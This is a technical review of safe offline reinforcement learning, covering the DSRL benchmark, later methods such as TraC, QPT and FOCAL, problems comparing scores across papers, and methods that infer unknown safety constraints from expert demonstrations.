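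Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method that doesn't depend on the cost limit, but they average its scores over three limits to be consistent with DSRL. The method's reward-seeking version has a normalised cost of 0.62 on CarPush2 and 0.60 on DroneCircle. If they used DSRL's standard limits, its average costs were about 21.3 and 10.3, slightly above the strictest limits of 20 and 10. Most of its other scores are low enough to rule out an average cost above the strictest limit.

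The average can be too strict as well as too lenient. An extra unit of cost counts four times as much at a limit of 20 as at a limit of 80, so one bad result at the strictest limit can outweigh two good ones. A method with costs of 50, 20 and 20 at the three limits would have a mean of 1.08 and fail, although it met two of them comfortably. Reporting the three normalised costs separately would fix both problems.

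### What the 2024 version changed

Liu and colleagues published a revised version of their 2023 paper in the *Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research* in July 2024. The 38 tasks and the average scores are unchanged. The new version adds standard deviations and gives results for all 38 tasks in its main table, where the earlier one showed 23, with the full set in an appendix. It also removes a factor of 100 that was in the formula for normalised reward but hadn't been applied in the 2023 tables. The Python package index lists only one release of DSRL, version 0.1.0, so different groups have probably been using the same code.

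The DSRL researchers first removed the cost limit and adjusted general settings until each method could complete the task. They then set a cost limit of 40 and searched for the best safety-related settings, followed by settings specific to each algorithm. They compared the candidates by running the trained policies in the simulator.

This departs significantly from the offline setting, because a hospital or factory with only a log couldn't try out dozens of policies to find the safest configuration. Liu and colleagues say they wanted to measure each method's maximum capability, and that tuning offline methods without a simulator is still an open research question. Measuring maximum capability is a fair aim for a benchmark, but a user who has to choose settings from the log alone should expect worse results.

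The limit of 40 used to choose the settings is the middle limit in Safety-Gymnasium but the loosest in Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive. If the same settings were used for every limit, methods in those two suites had to meet a limit of 10 with settings chosen for 40. The choice of which policy to score does fit the offline setting, because the reported scores come from the last policy of each training run rather than the one that did best in the simulator.

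### How DSRL's logs differ from real ones

The agents that produced DSRL's robot data had many accidents, though the learners have none while training on it. Liu and colleagues deliberately varied the cost limits to get both safe and unsafe behaviour, which gives the learner examples of what to avoid. This is harmless in a simulator, but collecting data this way on real machines would cause the accidents that offline learning is supposed to prevent.

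Every step in the logs also has a cost label. A simulator can automatically check whether a robot is inside a hazard, but a real log might contain only an incident report for a whole shift, or nothing for a near miss. DSRL therefore doesn't test whether a method can identify unsafe moments without labels.

As with Bullet-Safety-Gym, the final test uses the simulator that generated the data, so it doesn't show how a policy would perform under a real robot's physics. Li and colleagues found a related gap in MetaDrive when they trained policies online on generated maps and tested them on road layouts and traffic recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. Training on a greater variety of generated maps improved performance on other generated maps, but not on the real ones.

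Li and colleagues had already released a log of people driving in MetaDrive, one of DSRL's simulators, and used it to train two offline methods. The log has about 36,000 steps and a 97% success rate. DSRL's driving datasets are much larger and cover a wider range of behaviour, which makes them better for comparing methods at several cost limits. The human log contains few mistakes, so it is probably closer to the data a company would have.

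## What methods have achieved on DSRL since 2023

In the first DSRL results, BC-Safe, one of the simplest methods, stayed safe most often. It copies only the safe trajectories, and it met the cost limit on 31 of the 38 tasks. Two of the methods designed for safe offline learning met it on only eight. Later methods earn more reward than BC-Safe while keeping within the limit on most or all tasks, especially in driving. The size of this gain is hard to judge because papers use different cost limits and some seem to reuse older baseline scores.

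### The first baselines

Liu and colleagues tested seven methods, two of which only imitate the logged behaviour. BC-All applies ordinary behaviour cloning to the whole log. BC-Safe clones only the safe trajectories, and it doesn't need to predict costs because the log records each trajectory's total cost.

BCQ-Lag adds the Lagrangian method to BCQ, an offline form of Q-learning. BCQ trains a generative model to produce actions like those in the log. It then adjusts these actions slightly and picks the one with the highest Q-value. BCQ-Lag also learns a Q-function for cost, and subtracts the estimated cost times the multiplier λ from the estimated reward. BEAR-Lag does the same with BEAR, another algorithm that keeps the policy near the logged actions.

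CPQ (constraints penalised Q-learning) raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions so that it treats them as dangerous. When it updates its reward estimates, it ignores future reward that depends on an action whose estimated cost is over the limit.

COptiDICE assigns a weight to each step in the log. A weight of 3 means that the step's state and action would occur together three times as often under the desired policy as in the log, and a weight of 0 means that they never would. The algorithm searches for weights that give a high total reward, keep the estimated cost within the limit, and correspond to a pattern of visits that some policy could produce. It then trains a policy to imitate the reweighted log.

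The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) treats control as sequence prediction. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the next action from the last few steps. At each step t, the network receives the state and two totals for the rest of the episode:

$$\hat r_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} r_i, \qquad \hat c_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} c_i$$

These totals come from the log during training, but the user sets them at test time, so CDT needs no retraining for a new cost limit. If the user requests a reward of 300 and a cost of 20, and the robot's first step earns a reward of 10 and incurs a cost of 1, the targets become 290 and 19.

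A user can ask CDT for more reward than is possible at a given cost. For example, the user might ask for 400 when the best safe trajectory in the log earned 300 at the same cost. To handle such requests, CDT adds relabelled copies of good safe trajectories to its training data. A copy of the 300-reward trajectory might be labelled "400", which trains the network to respond with the best safe behaviour it has seen.

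### What the 2023 scores show

The averages below cover 23 tasks and come from the main results in the first version of the DSRL paper (June 2023). Each entry gives normalised reward, with normalised cost in parentheses. The last column counts the tasks with a normalised cost of at most 1 in the paper's complete results.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (15 tasks) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (5 tasks) | MetaDrive (3 tasks) | Safe tasks out of 38 |
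|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.34 (2.30) | 0.57 (3.35) | 0.49 (2.09) | 7 |
| BC-Safe | 0.27 (0.60) | 0.48 (0.84) | 0.20 (1.20) | 31 |
| CDT | 0.48 (1.01) | 0.66 (1.08) | 0.34 (0.59) | 21 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.41 (2.88) | 0.70 (3.70) | 0.51 (1.01) | 8 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.40 (2.06) | 0.55 (2.91) | 0.01 (0.30) | 14 |
| CPQ | 0.36 (3.15) | 0.17 (1.03) | −0.06 (0.05) | 20 |
| COptiDICE | 0.23 (1.54) | 0.44 (2.86) | 0.55 (2.22) | 8 |

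BCQ-Lag had a higher average cost on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks than BC-All, which does nothing to control cost. HalfCheetahVelocity alone accounts for 42% of BCQ-Lag's total cost on these tasks, but BCQ-Lag's average is still higher without that task (1.78 against 1.53).

On CarButton2, CPQ's cost was 12.5 times the limit. On AntVelocity it had no cost, but its normalised reward was −1.01, far below that of the worst recorded trajectory. It was safe on all nine driving tasks but earned rewards slightly below zero, so a count of safe tasks overstates how well it performed.

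CDT met the cost limit on all five velocity tasks, where outcomes are largely deterministic, but exceeded it on all eight Goal and Button tasks, where the layout changes at random. This is probably because some logged episodes went well only by luck, with the robot starting on a clear path. When the user requests high reward and low cost, CDT imitates those episodes, even if a hazard is now in the way.

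BC-Safe has the same weakness in principle, but it doesn't single out the luckiest episodes. Its main drawback is lower reward. Liu and colleagues write that it stays below the cost limit on all tasks, but their complete results include seven exceptions. The worst driving result, a cost of 3.25 on the task with hard roads and sparse traffic, looks like an anomaly, because BC-All's cost there was 1.80 and BC-Safe's next-highest driving cost was 0.40. That result alone pushes BC-Safe's three-task driving average in the table over the limit. Its average over all nine driving tasks is 0.58.

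### Why errors in estimated cost matter more

Liu and colleagues blame the erratic results of the Q-learning methods on inaccurate cost estimates. Small errors in estimated reward rarely matter much in ordinary offline learning, because the learner only has to rank actions correctly, but meeting a cost limit requires an accurate estimate of the actual cost.

A worked example makes the difference clear. Suppose the cost limit is 20 and the learner underestimates every cost by 10%. The Lagrangian method stops adjusting λ when the estimated cost equals the limit:

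$$0.9\,J_c = 20 \quad\Rightarrow\quad J_c \approx 22.2$$

The policy settles at a normalised cost of 1.11 and fails. Now suppose that the cost estimates are exact and the learner underestimates every reward by 10%. In the idealised version of the method, λ settles 10% lower, the balance between reward and cost is the same as before, and so is the policy. The error does no harm. (An error that affects some actions more than others can mislead the learner in either case.)

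Larger errors can produce the extremes in the table. If the estimated cost stays below 20 whatever the policy does, λ falls to zero and cost no longer affects the policy update. If the estimate stays above 20, λ keeps rising until the policy gives up reward to avoid any action with a high estimated cost.

The tests on altered datasets fit this explanation. When Liu and colleagues reduced the number of trajectories, BCQ-Lag and CPQ, which both rely on a learned cost function, became noticeably less safe, while CDT held up well. They also relabelled some dangerous trajectories as low-cost and high-reward, which leads the learner to underestimate cost. CPQ was among the worst affected, with much lower reward and higher cost on Safety-Gymnasium.

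### Doing without a cost estimate

If cost estimates are the weak point, a method can avoid them. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) does this with TraC, which sorts logged trajectories into good and bad examples and trains a policy to tell them apart.

TraC first ranks the trajectories within the cost limit by reward. The top share, such as the best half, counts as desirable. Every trajectory over the limit counts as undesirable, and on some tasks so do the safe trajectories with the lowest rewards. TraC then clones the whole log to get a reference policy, and scores a trajectory τ by comparing the new policy π with this reference:

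$$\psi(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \alpha \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here γ discounts later steps and α sets the scale. The score is positive when the new policy is, on balance, more likely than the reference to take the actions in the trajectory. Training raises the scores of desirable trajectories and lowers those of undesirable ones. Once a bad trajectory has a very low score, lowering it further barely improves the objective. If training instead minimised the log-probability of bad actions directly, the benefit would not level off in this way, and Gong and colleagues point out that this can make training unstable.

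TraC needs neither a Q-function nor a multiplier. It was safe on 34 of the 38 tasks under DSRL's own protocol, with the same three cost limits per task. The exceptions were the two CarCircle tasks and the velocity tasks for Swimmer and HalfCheetah, where its normalised costs ranged from 1.85 to 3.21.

Without pretraining the reference policy, the average reward on the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and the average cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71. Replacing the policy with a reference that rates all actions as equally likely made little difference on seven of the eight tasks, but on AntCircle it raised the cost from 0.98 to 4.73.

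TraC's weakness is that it labels whole trajectories (or long segments of them) as desirable or undesirable. If the cost limit is 20, a trajectory with a cost of 21 is as undesirable as one with a cost of 200, and the method discourages the safe steps in it along with the unsafe ones. With enough data, the safe steps should also appear in desirable trajectories, which would partly offset this.

### Putting the cost estimate to better use

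Other methods still use a cost estimate but rely on it less. LSPC, a latent safety-constrained approach from Koirala and colleagues, first trains a generative model that turns a state and a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an action. Training gives more weight to logged actions with a low estimated future cost, so latent vectors near the centre of their range tend to produce familiar, low-cost actions. A second network then chooses the latent vector with the highest expected reward from within this central region.

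Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine CDT with Q-learning. Their method, QPT, trains a transformer on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}} - \alpha_1\, \mathbb{E}[Q^r] + \alpha_2\, \mathbb{E}[Q^c]$$

The first term rewards copying the log accurately, as in CDT. The others push the policy towards actions with high estimated reward Q^r and low estimated cost Q^c. This should help the policy combine the safe parts of several mediocre trajectories into one good one, which pure copying does badly.

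QPT also uses the Q-functions when it acts. By default, it generates 50 actions, each from a slightly different reward request but the same cost allowance. It discards those whose estimated cost exceeds the remaining allowance and takes the one with the highest estimated reward from the rest. This automates much of the trial and error that CDT's users need to find a good reward request.

Hu and colleagues tested the parts of QPT separately on HopperVelocity. A plain transformer got a reward of 0.04 at a cost of 1.49, and adding CDT's relabelled trajectories improved this to 0.54 at 0.65. Adding only the reward term then gave 0.85 at 0.99, close to the cost limit, while adding only the cost term gave 0.15 at 0.22. Adding both terms gave 0.69 at 0.51, and choosing among 50 actions raised the reward to 0.88 and lowered the cost to 0.45. They picked this task partly because QPT did well on it,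 and the gains on their other test task, in driving, were smaller.

QPT's method of estimating cost looks questionable. Hu and colleagues train two copies of each Q-function and use the lower of the two estimates in their training targets. This is a standard precaution against overestimating reward, but it also pushes the cost estimate down, which makes actions look safer than they are. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* introduces FOCAL, which uses the lower estimate for reward and the higher one for future constraint violations.

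The next table compares the later methods, again with normalised cost in parentheses. The BC-Safe rows give the results for simple copying under the same limits. The LSPC scores come from tests in the FOCAL paper.

| Method | Tasks | Cost limits | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 38 | DSRL's three per task | 0.34 (0.75) | 0.52 (0.82) | 0.18 (0.58) |
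| TraC | 38 | DSRL's three per task | 0.40 (0.92) | 0.61 (0.52) | 0.53 (0.55) |
| BC-Safe | 38 | 10 | 0.36 (0.74) | 0.58 (0.44) | 0.36 (0.13) |
| QPT | 38 | 10 | 0.42 (0.69) | 0.62 (0.60) | 0.71 (0.84) |
| LSPC | 26 | 10 for Safety-Gymnasium, 5 for the rest | 0.49 (1.29) | 0.43 (0.32) | 0.59 (1.22) |

Progress is clearest in driving, where TraC roughly tripled BC-Safe's reward and QPT roughly doubled it. The gains on the robot tasks are modest. TraC averages a reward of 0.27 on the 16 navigation tasks, compared with 0.23 for BC-Safe.

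LSPC was safe on 15 of its 26 tasks. FOCAL, which estimates whether the robot can still avoid a violation from a given state, was safe on all 26.

QPT stayed within the cost limit on all 38 tasks, but its reward was low on some of them. Its normalised reward was −0.15 on CarButton1 and −0.33 on CarButton2, below that of the lowest-reward recorded trajectory. FOCAL's rewards on the same two tasks were −0.01 and 0.00. None of these methods has found a policy that presses the buttons well at a cost limit of 10.

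### Why scores don't carry over between papers

Plain behaviour cloning has a normalised cost of 1.38 on CarButton1 in the 2023 DSRL paper and 6.19 in the FOCAL paper of November 2026. The method trains on the whole dataset without using a cost limit, so the two scores should come from much the same policy.

Most of the gap between 1.38 and 6.19 comes from the different cost limits. DSRL averages over three limits, so a fixed policy with a cost of C per episode scores 7C/240, and a score of 1.38 corresponds to a cost of about 47. The FOCAL paper uses a single limit of 10, under which the same cost would score 4.7. Its reported 6.19 corresponds to a cost of 62, which is still about 30% higher. Different training runs or settings could explain the remaining difference.

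The change in cost limits can also change whether a method passes. On CarGoal1, behavior cloning is well within the limit in the 2023 paper, with a normalized cost of 0.33, but exceeds it in the FOCAL paper, with 1.54.

Switching from DSRL's cost limits to the FOCAL paper's multiplies the cost score of a policy that ignores the limit by 24/7, or about 3.4, in all three suites. This factor does not always make the two papers' scores comparable. For the cloned policy on AntVelocity, it converts the 2023 score to 12.8, close to the 12.19 in the FOCAL paper. On HalfCheetahVelocity, it gives 44.9, but the FOCAL paper reports 17.93. Those scores correspond to actual costs of about 449 and 179 per episode, so something other than the limit must differ.

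Results for LSPC show a similar mismatch. Its reward-seeking version had a cost of 0.60 on DroneCircle in Koirala and colleagues' tests, which would be about 2.1 at the FOCAL paper's cost limit. The FOCAL paper reports a cost of 0.00 and a reward of 0.34, which suggests a much more cautious policy. The FOCAL paper may have tested a different version of LSPC or used different settings.

No conversion exists at all for methods that take the limit into account, because a new limit produces a new policy. Even two papers that use the same limit can disagree. The normalised costs on CarButton1 also raise a different problem:

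| Source | Cost limits | BC-All | CDT | BCQ-Lag | CPQ | COptiDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | 20, 40, 80 | 1.38 | 1.60 | 1.63 | 9.66 | 1.68 |
| Hu and colleagues, September 2026 | 10 | not tested | 4.91 | 1.63 | 9.66 | 1.68 |
| FOCAL paper, November 2026 | 10 | 6.19 | 7.05 | 6.68 | 40.06 | 4.63 |

Hu and colleagues report running the baselines themselves with a cost limit of 10 for every task. Yet their reward and cost scores for BCQ-Lag, CPQ and COptiDICE on all four Button tasks match the 2023 scores to two decimal places. On the two CarGoal tasks, their scores for the same three methods instead match the FOCAL paper's. Separate training runs would almost never agree this closely, so the table most likely mixes new results with scores from earlier publications, some of which used looser limits.

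This affects one of the paper's main claims, that QPT is the only method to stay safe on every task. BC-Safe is safe on 37 of the 38 tasks in the same results. Its one failure, a reward of 0.54 at a cost of 3.38 on CarCircle2, is also identical to the 2023 entry. BC-Safe might also have failed at a limit of 10, since a lower limit leaves it fewer trajectories to copy, but an old score at other limits doesn't show that. QPT still has a higher reward than BC-Safe on 33 of the 38 tasks.

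The FOCAL paper reports CPQ's cost on CarButton1 as 40.06 with a standard deviation of 5.71, while Gong and colleagues report 9.66 with the same standard deviation. The standard deviations for CDT, BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE on this task also match, although the averages are far apart. The FOCAL paper's standard deviations for these four baselines therefore probably come from older experiments, which makes them unreliable for judging whether a difference is real.

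Gong and colleagues' baseline averages are also identical to those in the DSRL paper. This is much less of a problem because they kept DSRL's tasks, limits and number of seeds, so the old scores measure the same thing as their new ones. Their comparison is the easiest to interpret of those discussed here.

### Tuning with a simulator

Liu and colleagues, like others, tuned with the simulator, which a user with only logged data can't do. But they used one fixed set of hyperparameters for CDT on all tasks.

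Hu and colleagues went further and used simulated scores to choose which results to report. They chose the configuration with the highest reward among those with a normalised cost below 1, or the one with the lowest cost if none qualified. This rule favours configurations that only just pass. QPT's normalised cost is between 0.90 and 0.99 on 13 of the 38 tasks. Each score averages 60 episodes, so some of these policies may have passed by chance and could exceed the limit if tested again.

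QPT's results depend on its settings. On HopperVelocity, reward rose as Hu and colleagues increased the weight on estimated reward up to 1, then fell sharply at 2. Someone without a simulator would have no direct way to predict that drop.

TraC uses different settings for each suite, including the share of safe trajectories it treats as desirable (half for the robot tasks, a quarter for driving) and the length of the segments it classifies. Gong and colleagues tested several of these settings in simulation and found that TraC was fairly robust to changes in them. They suggested that tuning for individual tasks could improve it further.

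FOCAL comes closer to the offline setting because it uses one set of hyperparameters for all 26 tasks, but its number of candidate actions per step was chosen using simulated results on five of those tasks. Raising this number from 1 to 16 increased its reward on HopperVelocity from 0.50 to 0.83.

An offline user could instead estimate each candidate's cost from the logged data. But that estimate has the same weakness as the inaccurate cost estimates in BCQ-Lag and CPQ, and choosing the best-looking of many candidates favours those whose costs are underestimated. BC-Safe's only safety setting is the cost limit, which the user already knows. This gives it an advantage here that the score tables don't show.

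## Inferring an unknown constraint from demonstrations

DSRL's logs can record a cost at every step only because someone wrote a rule for what counts as unsafe. But people often follow rules they couldn't write down. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers, who choose their speed and their gap to other cars based on the traffic, the weather and social norms. A log of careful driving may contain no cost labels, but it still shows what the drivers avoided.

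Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) tries to infer the unseen constraint from such demonstrations. The learner knows the reward and assumes that the demonstrators are experts who earn about as much as the constraint allows. If they pass up an easy gain in reward, the learner infers that the constraint ruled it out. It looks for the smallest constraint that explains these choices, because a ban on everything the experts never did would also explain them but would be far too restrictive.

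Inferring a constraint from demonstrations depends on knowing the reward. A driver who always takes the coast road may know that the motorway is closed, or may prefer the view. In *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) point out that many combinations of reward and constraint can produce the same trajectories. They also expect their method to learn a constraint that makes the experts' mistakes look optimal, if the experts make any. Their method infers a limit on total cost, as in a CMDP, while most other ICRL methods infer a per-step constraint, which is a set of forbidden states and actions.

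### A short route that nobody takes

Suppose a robot has to cross a grid to reach a goal. The short route takes 4 steps, a detour takes 6, and every step has a reward of −1. Five demonstrations all take the detour.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, weigh such evidence with a maximum-entropy model, in which experts favour trajectories with high reward but don't always choose the best one. If C is the set of forbidden states and actions, a trajectory τ that avoids C has the probability

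$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\tau' \text{ avoids } C} e^{\beta r(\tau')}$$

and any other trajectory has a probability of zero. Here r(τ) is the trajectory's total reward, and β is how strongly the experts pursue reward. Z(C) makes the probabilities of all allowed trajectories add up to 1.

With β = 1 and no constraint, the probability that an expert takes the detour is

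$$\frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-4} + e^{-6}} = \frac{1}{1+e^2} \approx 0.119$$

If the short route is blocked, the probability of taking the detour is 1. Five independent demonstrations of the detour therefore favour a blockage by 1/0.119⁵, or about 41,500 to 1. This ratio is very sensitive to β. If the experts care half as much about reward (β = 0.5), it falls to about 710 to 1.

A constraint can't change the rewards of the demonstrated trajectories, so it can make them more likely only by lowering Z(C). It does this by forbidding routes that the experts would otherwise probably have taken. Forbidding a 40-step route would barely lower Z(C). Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds one constraint at a time, choosing whichever removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration. If a sixth expert took the short route, the likelihood of "the short route is blocked" would fall to zero, however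 many others had avoided it.

Extra constraints also keep raising the likelihood. Suppose the grid also has an 8-step route. With the short route blocked, the detour has a probability of 0.88, and five demonstrations of it have a probability of 0.53. Blocking the 8-step route too raises both to 1, although experts had little reason to take that route anyway. A preference for small constraints keeps the learner from adding another one for such a minor gain.

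The demonstrations don't show where on the short route the obstacle is. The route has three cells between the start and the goal, and blocking any one, any two or all three makes the detour certain, so all seven possibilities have the same likelihood. A preference for the smallest constraint narrows them down to the three single cells. More demonstrations of the detour, however many, would not distinguish between these cells, but a demonstration of a different task might, if an expert drove safely through one of them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem ill-posed because different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well.

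### Training the policy and the constraint in turn

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm needs a finite list of states and a known model of how actions change them. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) replaced the list with a neural network ζ(s, a), which estimates the probability that action a is allowed in state s. Training alternates between the policy and this network:

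1. Train a policy to earn reward under the current constraint, using the Lagrangian method.
2. Run the policy to collect trajectories.
3. Update the network to rate the experts' steps as more acceptable and the policy's steps as less acceptable, with a penalty for forbidding too much.
4. Repeat until the policy behaves like the experts.

Apart from the penalty, the update in step 3 follows the gradient of the log-likelihood:

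$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla \log \zeta(\tau_i) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \zeta(\tau)\big]$$

The first term averages over the N expert trajectories and the second over those of the current policy π. The terms cancel when the policy and the experts behave the same way. On the grid, the first policy takes the short route, the network lowers its ratings there, and the next policy takes the detour. By then the network may have marked all three cells as forbidden, because the policy visited them and the experts did not.

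The rating of a whole trajectory, ζ(τ), is the product of its steps' ratings, so a 1,000-step trajectory with every step rated 0.99 has a rating of about 0.00004. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, argue that multiplying the ratings can make an agent very conservative, because one unfamiliar step can give the whole trajectory a low rating.

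The likelihood above also assumes that actions have predictable results. On an icy road, a driver may avoid the edge because the car might skid, even though driving there is legal. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extended the method to systems with random outcomes by estimating the experts' tolerance for risk along with the constraint.

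### A benchmark with trained experts

ICRL had no common benchmark until Guiliang Liu and colleagues released one in 2022, which they revised in 2023. Five of its tasks are altered versions of standard robot tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, each with a limit on the robot's position. Half-Cheetah, Ant and Walker move more easily backwards than forwards, so they may not go further back than x = −3. Swimmer moves more easily forwards, so it must stay behind x = 0.5.

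In Biased Pendulum, the fifth robot task, a cart balances a pole for up to 100 steps. The reward is 0.1 per step on the right and rises to 1 per step at x = −0.01 and further left, but the cart must not go past x = −0.015. The cart can therefore earn the full reward without violating the constraint only in a strip 0.005 units wide.

The two highway tasks use HighD, a dataset of traffic recorded on German highways. Liu and colleagues divided it into 3,041 scenarios. The learner controls one car, and the others follow their recorded trajectories. One task limits the car's speed to 40 m/s (144 km/h), and the other requires it to stay at least 20 m from other cars.

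The expert demonstrations come from trained agents, even for highway driving. Scoring a learned constraint requires knowing the true one, and nobody knows exactly which constraints the recorded drivers obeyed. Liu and colleagues therefore chose the constraints themselves, trained a Lagrangian version of PPO with access to them, and kept only the episodes without violations.

Practical problems determined the highway limits. Speed limits of 30 or 35 m/s would have been closer to the law in most countries, but many recorded cars were already going faster when their scenario began. A two-second gap at the average speed of about 30 m/s would be 60 m, but agents trained with that rule often drove off the road to keep their distance. The final limit of 20 m is a gap of only two-thirds of a second at that speed. The highway tasks therefore test whether a method can recover an artificial rule in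 realistic traffic. This is easier to score than whether a method learns what human drivers consider safe, but less useful.

### Four baselines

Liu and colleagues compared four methods, all of which alternate between updating a policy and a constraint:

- GACL (generative adversarial constraint learning) trains a network to give expert-like steps a rating near 1 and other steps a rating near 0, then adds the logarithm of the rating to the reward. A rating of 0.01 costs the policy 4.6 points of reward. It doesn't use a Lagrange multiplier.
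- BC2L (binary classifier constraint learning) trains a classifier to tell the experts' steps from the policy's, and uses its output as the cost in Lagrangian training. It doesn't use the maximum-entropy model.
- MECL (maximum entropy constraint learning) is Anwar and colleagues' method.
- VICRL (variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning), which Liu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, learns a probability distribution for how acceptable each action is. For example, the distributions Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have an average of 0.9, but the first is about three times as spread out. Training requires the policy to satisfy constraints sampled from these distributions, so uncertainty should make it more cautious.

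The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which each method's policy violated the true constraint:

| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Biased Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Highway, speed | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, distance | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

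VICRL had fewer violations and higher rewards than BC2L and MECL on most tasks, which fits Liu and colleagues' conclusion that it generally does better. But GACL matched or beat VICRL's violation rate on six of the seven tasks, and VICRL's advantage over it is in reward. On Ant, VICRL earned about 13,700 before any violation, compared with GACL's 7,200. On the highway tasks, GACL's average rewards were −19.3 and −17.0 because its car often left the road. On Swimmer, however, GACL had fewer violations and three times VICRL's reward.

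Even the best result on Biased Pendulum is poor. VICRL averaged a reward of 6.6, whereas a cart that balanced on the right-hand side for all 100 steps would earn 10. VICRL had evidently not learned to use the narrow strip where the reward is highest.

### Experts who break the rule

Real demonstrators make mistakes, so Liu and colleagues also added random actions while generating the expert data, until 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a violation. On Half-Cheetah, the learned policies violated the constraint more often and earned less reward as this share rose. GACL and BC2L were especially vulnerable. MECL was the most robust, but it also did much worse at 80%. A neural network's ratings never quite reach zero, so a single bad demonstration can't rule out a constraint as it does in Scobee and Sastry's original algorithm, and this probably helps.

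Random noise in the robot's motion did less harm. Most methods tolerated noise up to a scale of about 0.1, and a moderate amount reduced violations for MECL and BC2L, which learned stricter constraints. When the highway task had both a speed and a distance constraint, violation rates stayed about the same but rewards fell considerably.

Human demonstrations are a harder test. Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 of them with a keyboard for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, all without a violation. They used these to compare ICRL methods with their own, which imitates safe behaviour without recovering a constraint. The table shows reward, with cost in parentheses:

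| Task | Human | PPO without a constraint | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 11.4 (0) | 26.7 (57.2) | 21.9 (63.0) |
| PointCircle2 | 24.3 (0) | 32.6 (408.7) | 26.3 (5.5) |
| CarButton1 | 14.1 (0) | 11.7 (431.8) | −14.1 (34.7) |
| CarPush2 | 7.5 (0) | 0.7 (238.6) | −9.1 (55.8) |

VICRL did well on Circle, where the boundaries are fixed. On Goal, where the hazards move between episodes, it was no safer than PPO, even though Papadopoulos and Vouros had tuned it on that task. On Button and Push, it cut costs sharply but failed at the tasks. Anwar and colleagues' method had higher costs than VICRL on Circle, Button and Push with both settings tested.

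Human behaviour may not fit the assumptions behind ICRL. On Goal, the human earned less than half of PPO's reward. Some of that gap probably reflects slow keyboard control rather than caution, but all of it would count as evidence of a constraint under the maximum-entropy model. On Button and Push, the human earned more than PPO, so the learner may have visited many of the places the human didn't because it was clumsy, not because they were shortcuts the human had avoided. ICRL marks these places as possible constraint violations in both cases.

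### Inferring a constraint from a fixed log

None of these experiments is offline in DSRL's sense. The demonstrations are fixed, but every round of ICRL trains a new policy by trial and error in a simulator. The early rounds use a poor estimate of the constraint, so their policies are likely to break it, which would be dangerous on a real machine.

*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) introduced an offline method called ICSDICE. It uses a log of trajectories from both experts and other policies. The log needs no cost labels, but the expert trajectories must be identified.

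ICSDICE searches for a policy that would get more reward than the experts did. Like COptiDICE, it represents this policy by reweighting the steps in the log, and a penalty keeps the policy close to behaviour the log covers. If the experts got as much reward as the constraint allowed, any policy that gets more must break the constraint somewhere. ICSDICE therefore assigns a cost to at least one step that the policy takes and the experts don't, while trying to keep the number of costly steps small. On the grid, the higher-reward policy takes the short route for a reward of −4 instead of −6, so at least one of the three cells on that route must be forbidden.

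However, ICSDICE can find the short route only from a log in which some robot has tried it, so collecting the data may involve accidents, as with DSRL.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) introduces CF-KKT, which learns constraints from safe expert trajectories alone. CF-KKT first uses these trajectories to learn a model of the robot's motion. It then randomly changes the actions in a short stretch of a demonstration and uses the model to predict the result. If the changed actions would have earned more reward than the expert's, including the estimated reward after the stretch ends, CF-KKT treats them as a probable violation and trains a constraint network to mark them as unsafe.

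CF-KKT also uses the demonstrations directly. At the best point that a constraint allows, any small change that would increase the reward breaks the constraint. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions express this as equations, and training pushes the network towards satisfying an approximate version of them. The exact version links all the steps of a trajectory and made training numerically unstable.

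Zhang and colleagues prove that if the expert is optimal and both the model and the estimate of later reward are exact, a changed stretch with a higher total return must contain a violation. In practice, the model is least reliable away from the demonstrations, where CF-KKT uses it. Small random changes are also more likely to find a nearby shortcut, such as cutting a corner, than an entirely different route. On the grid, they might never lead the robot from the detour to the short route.

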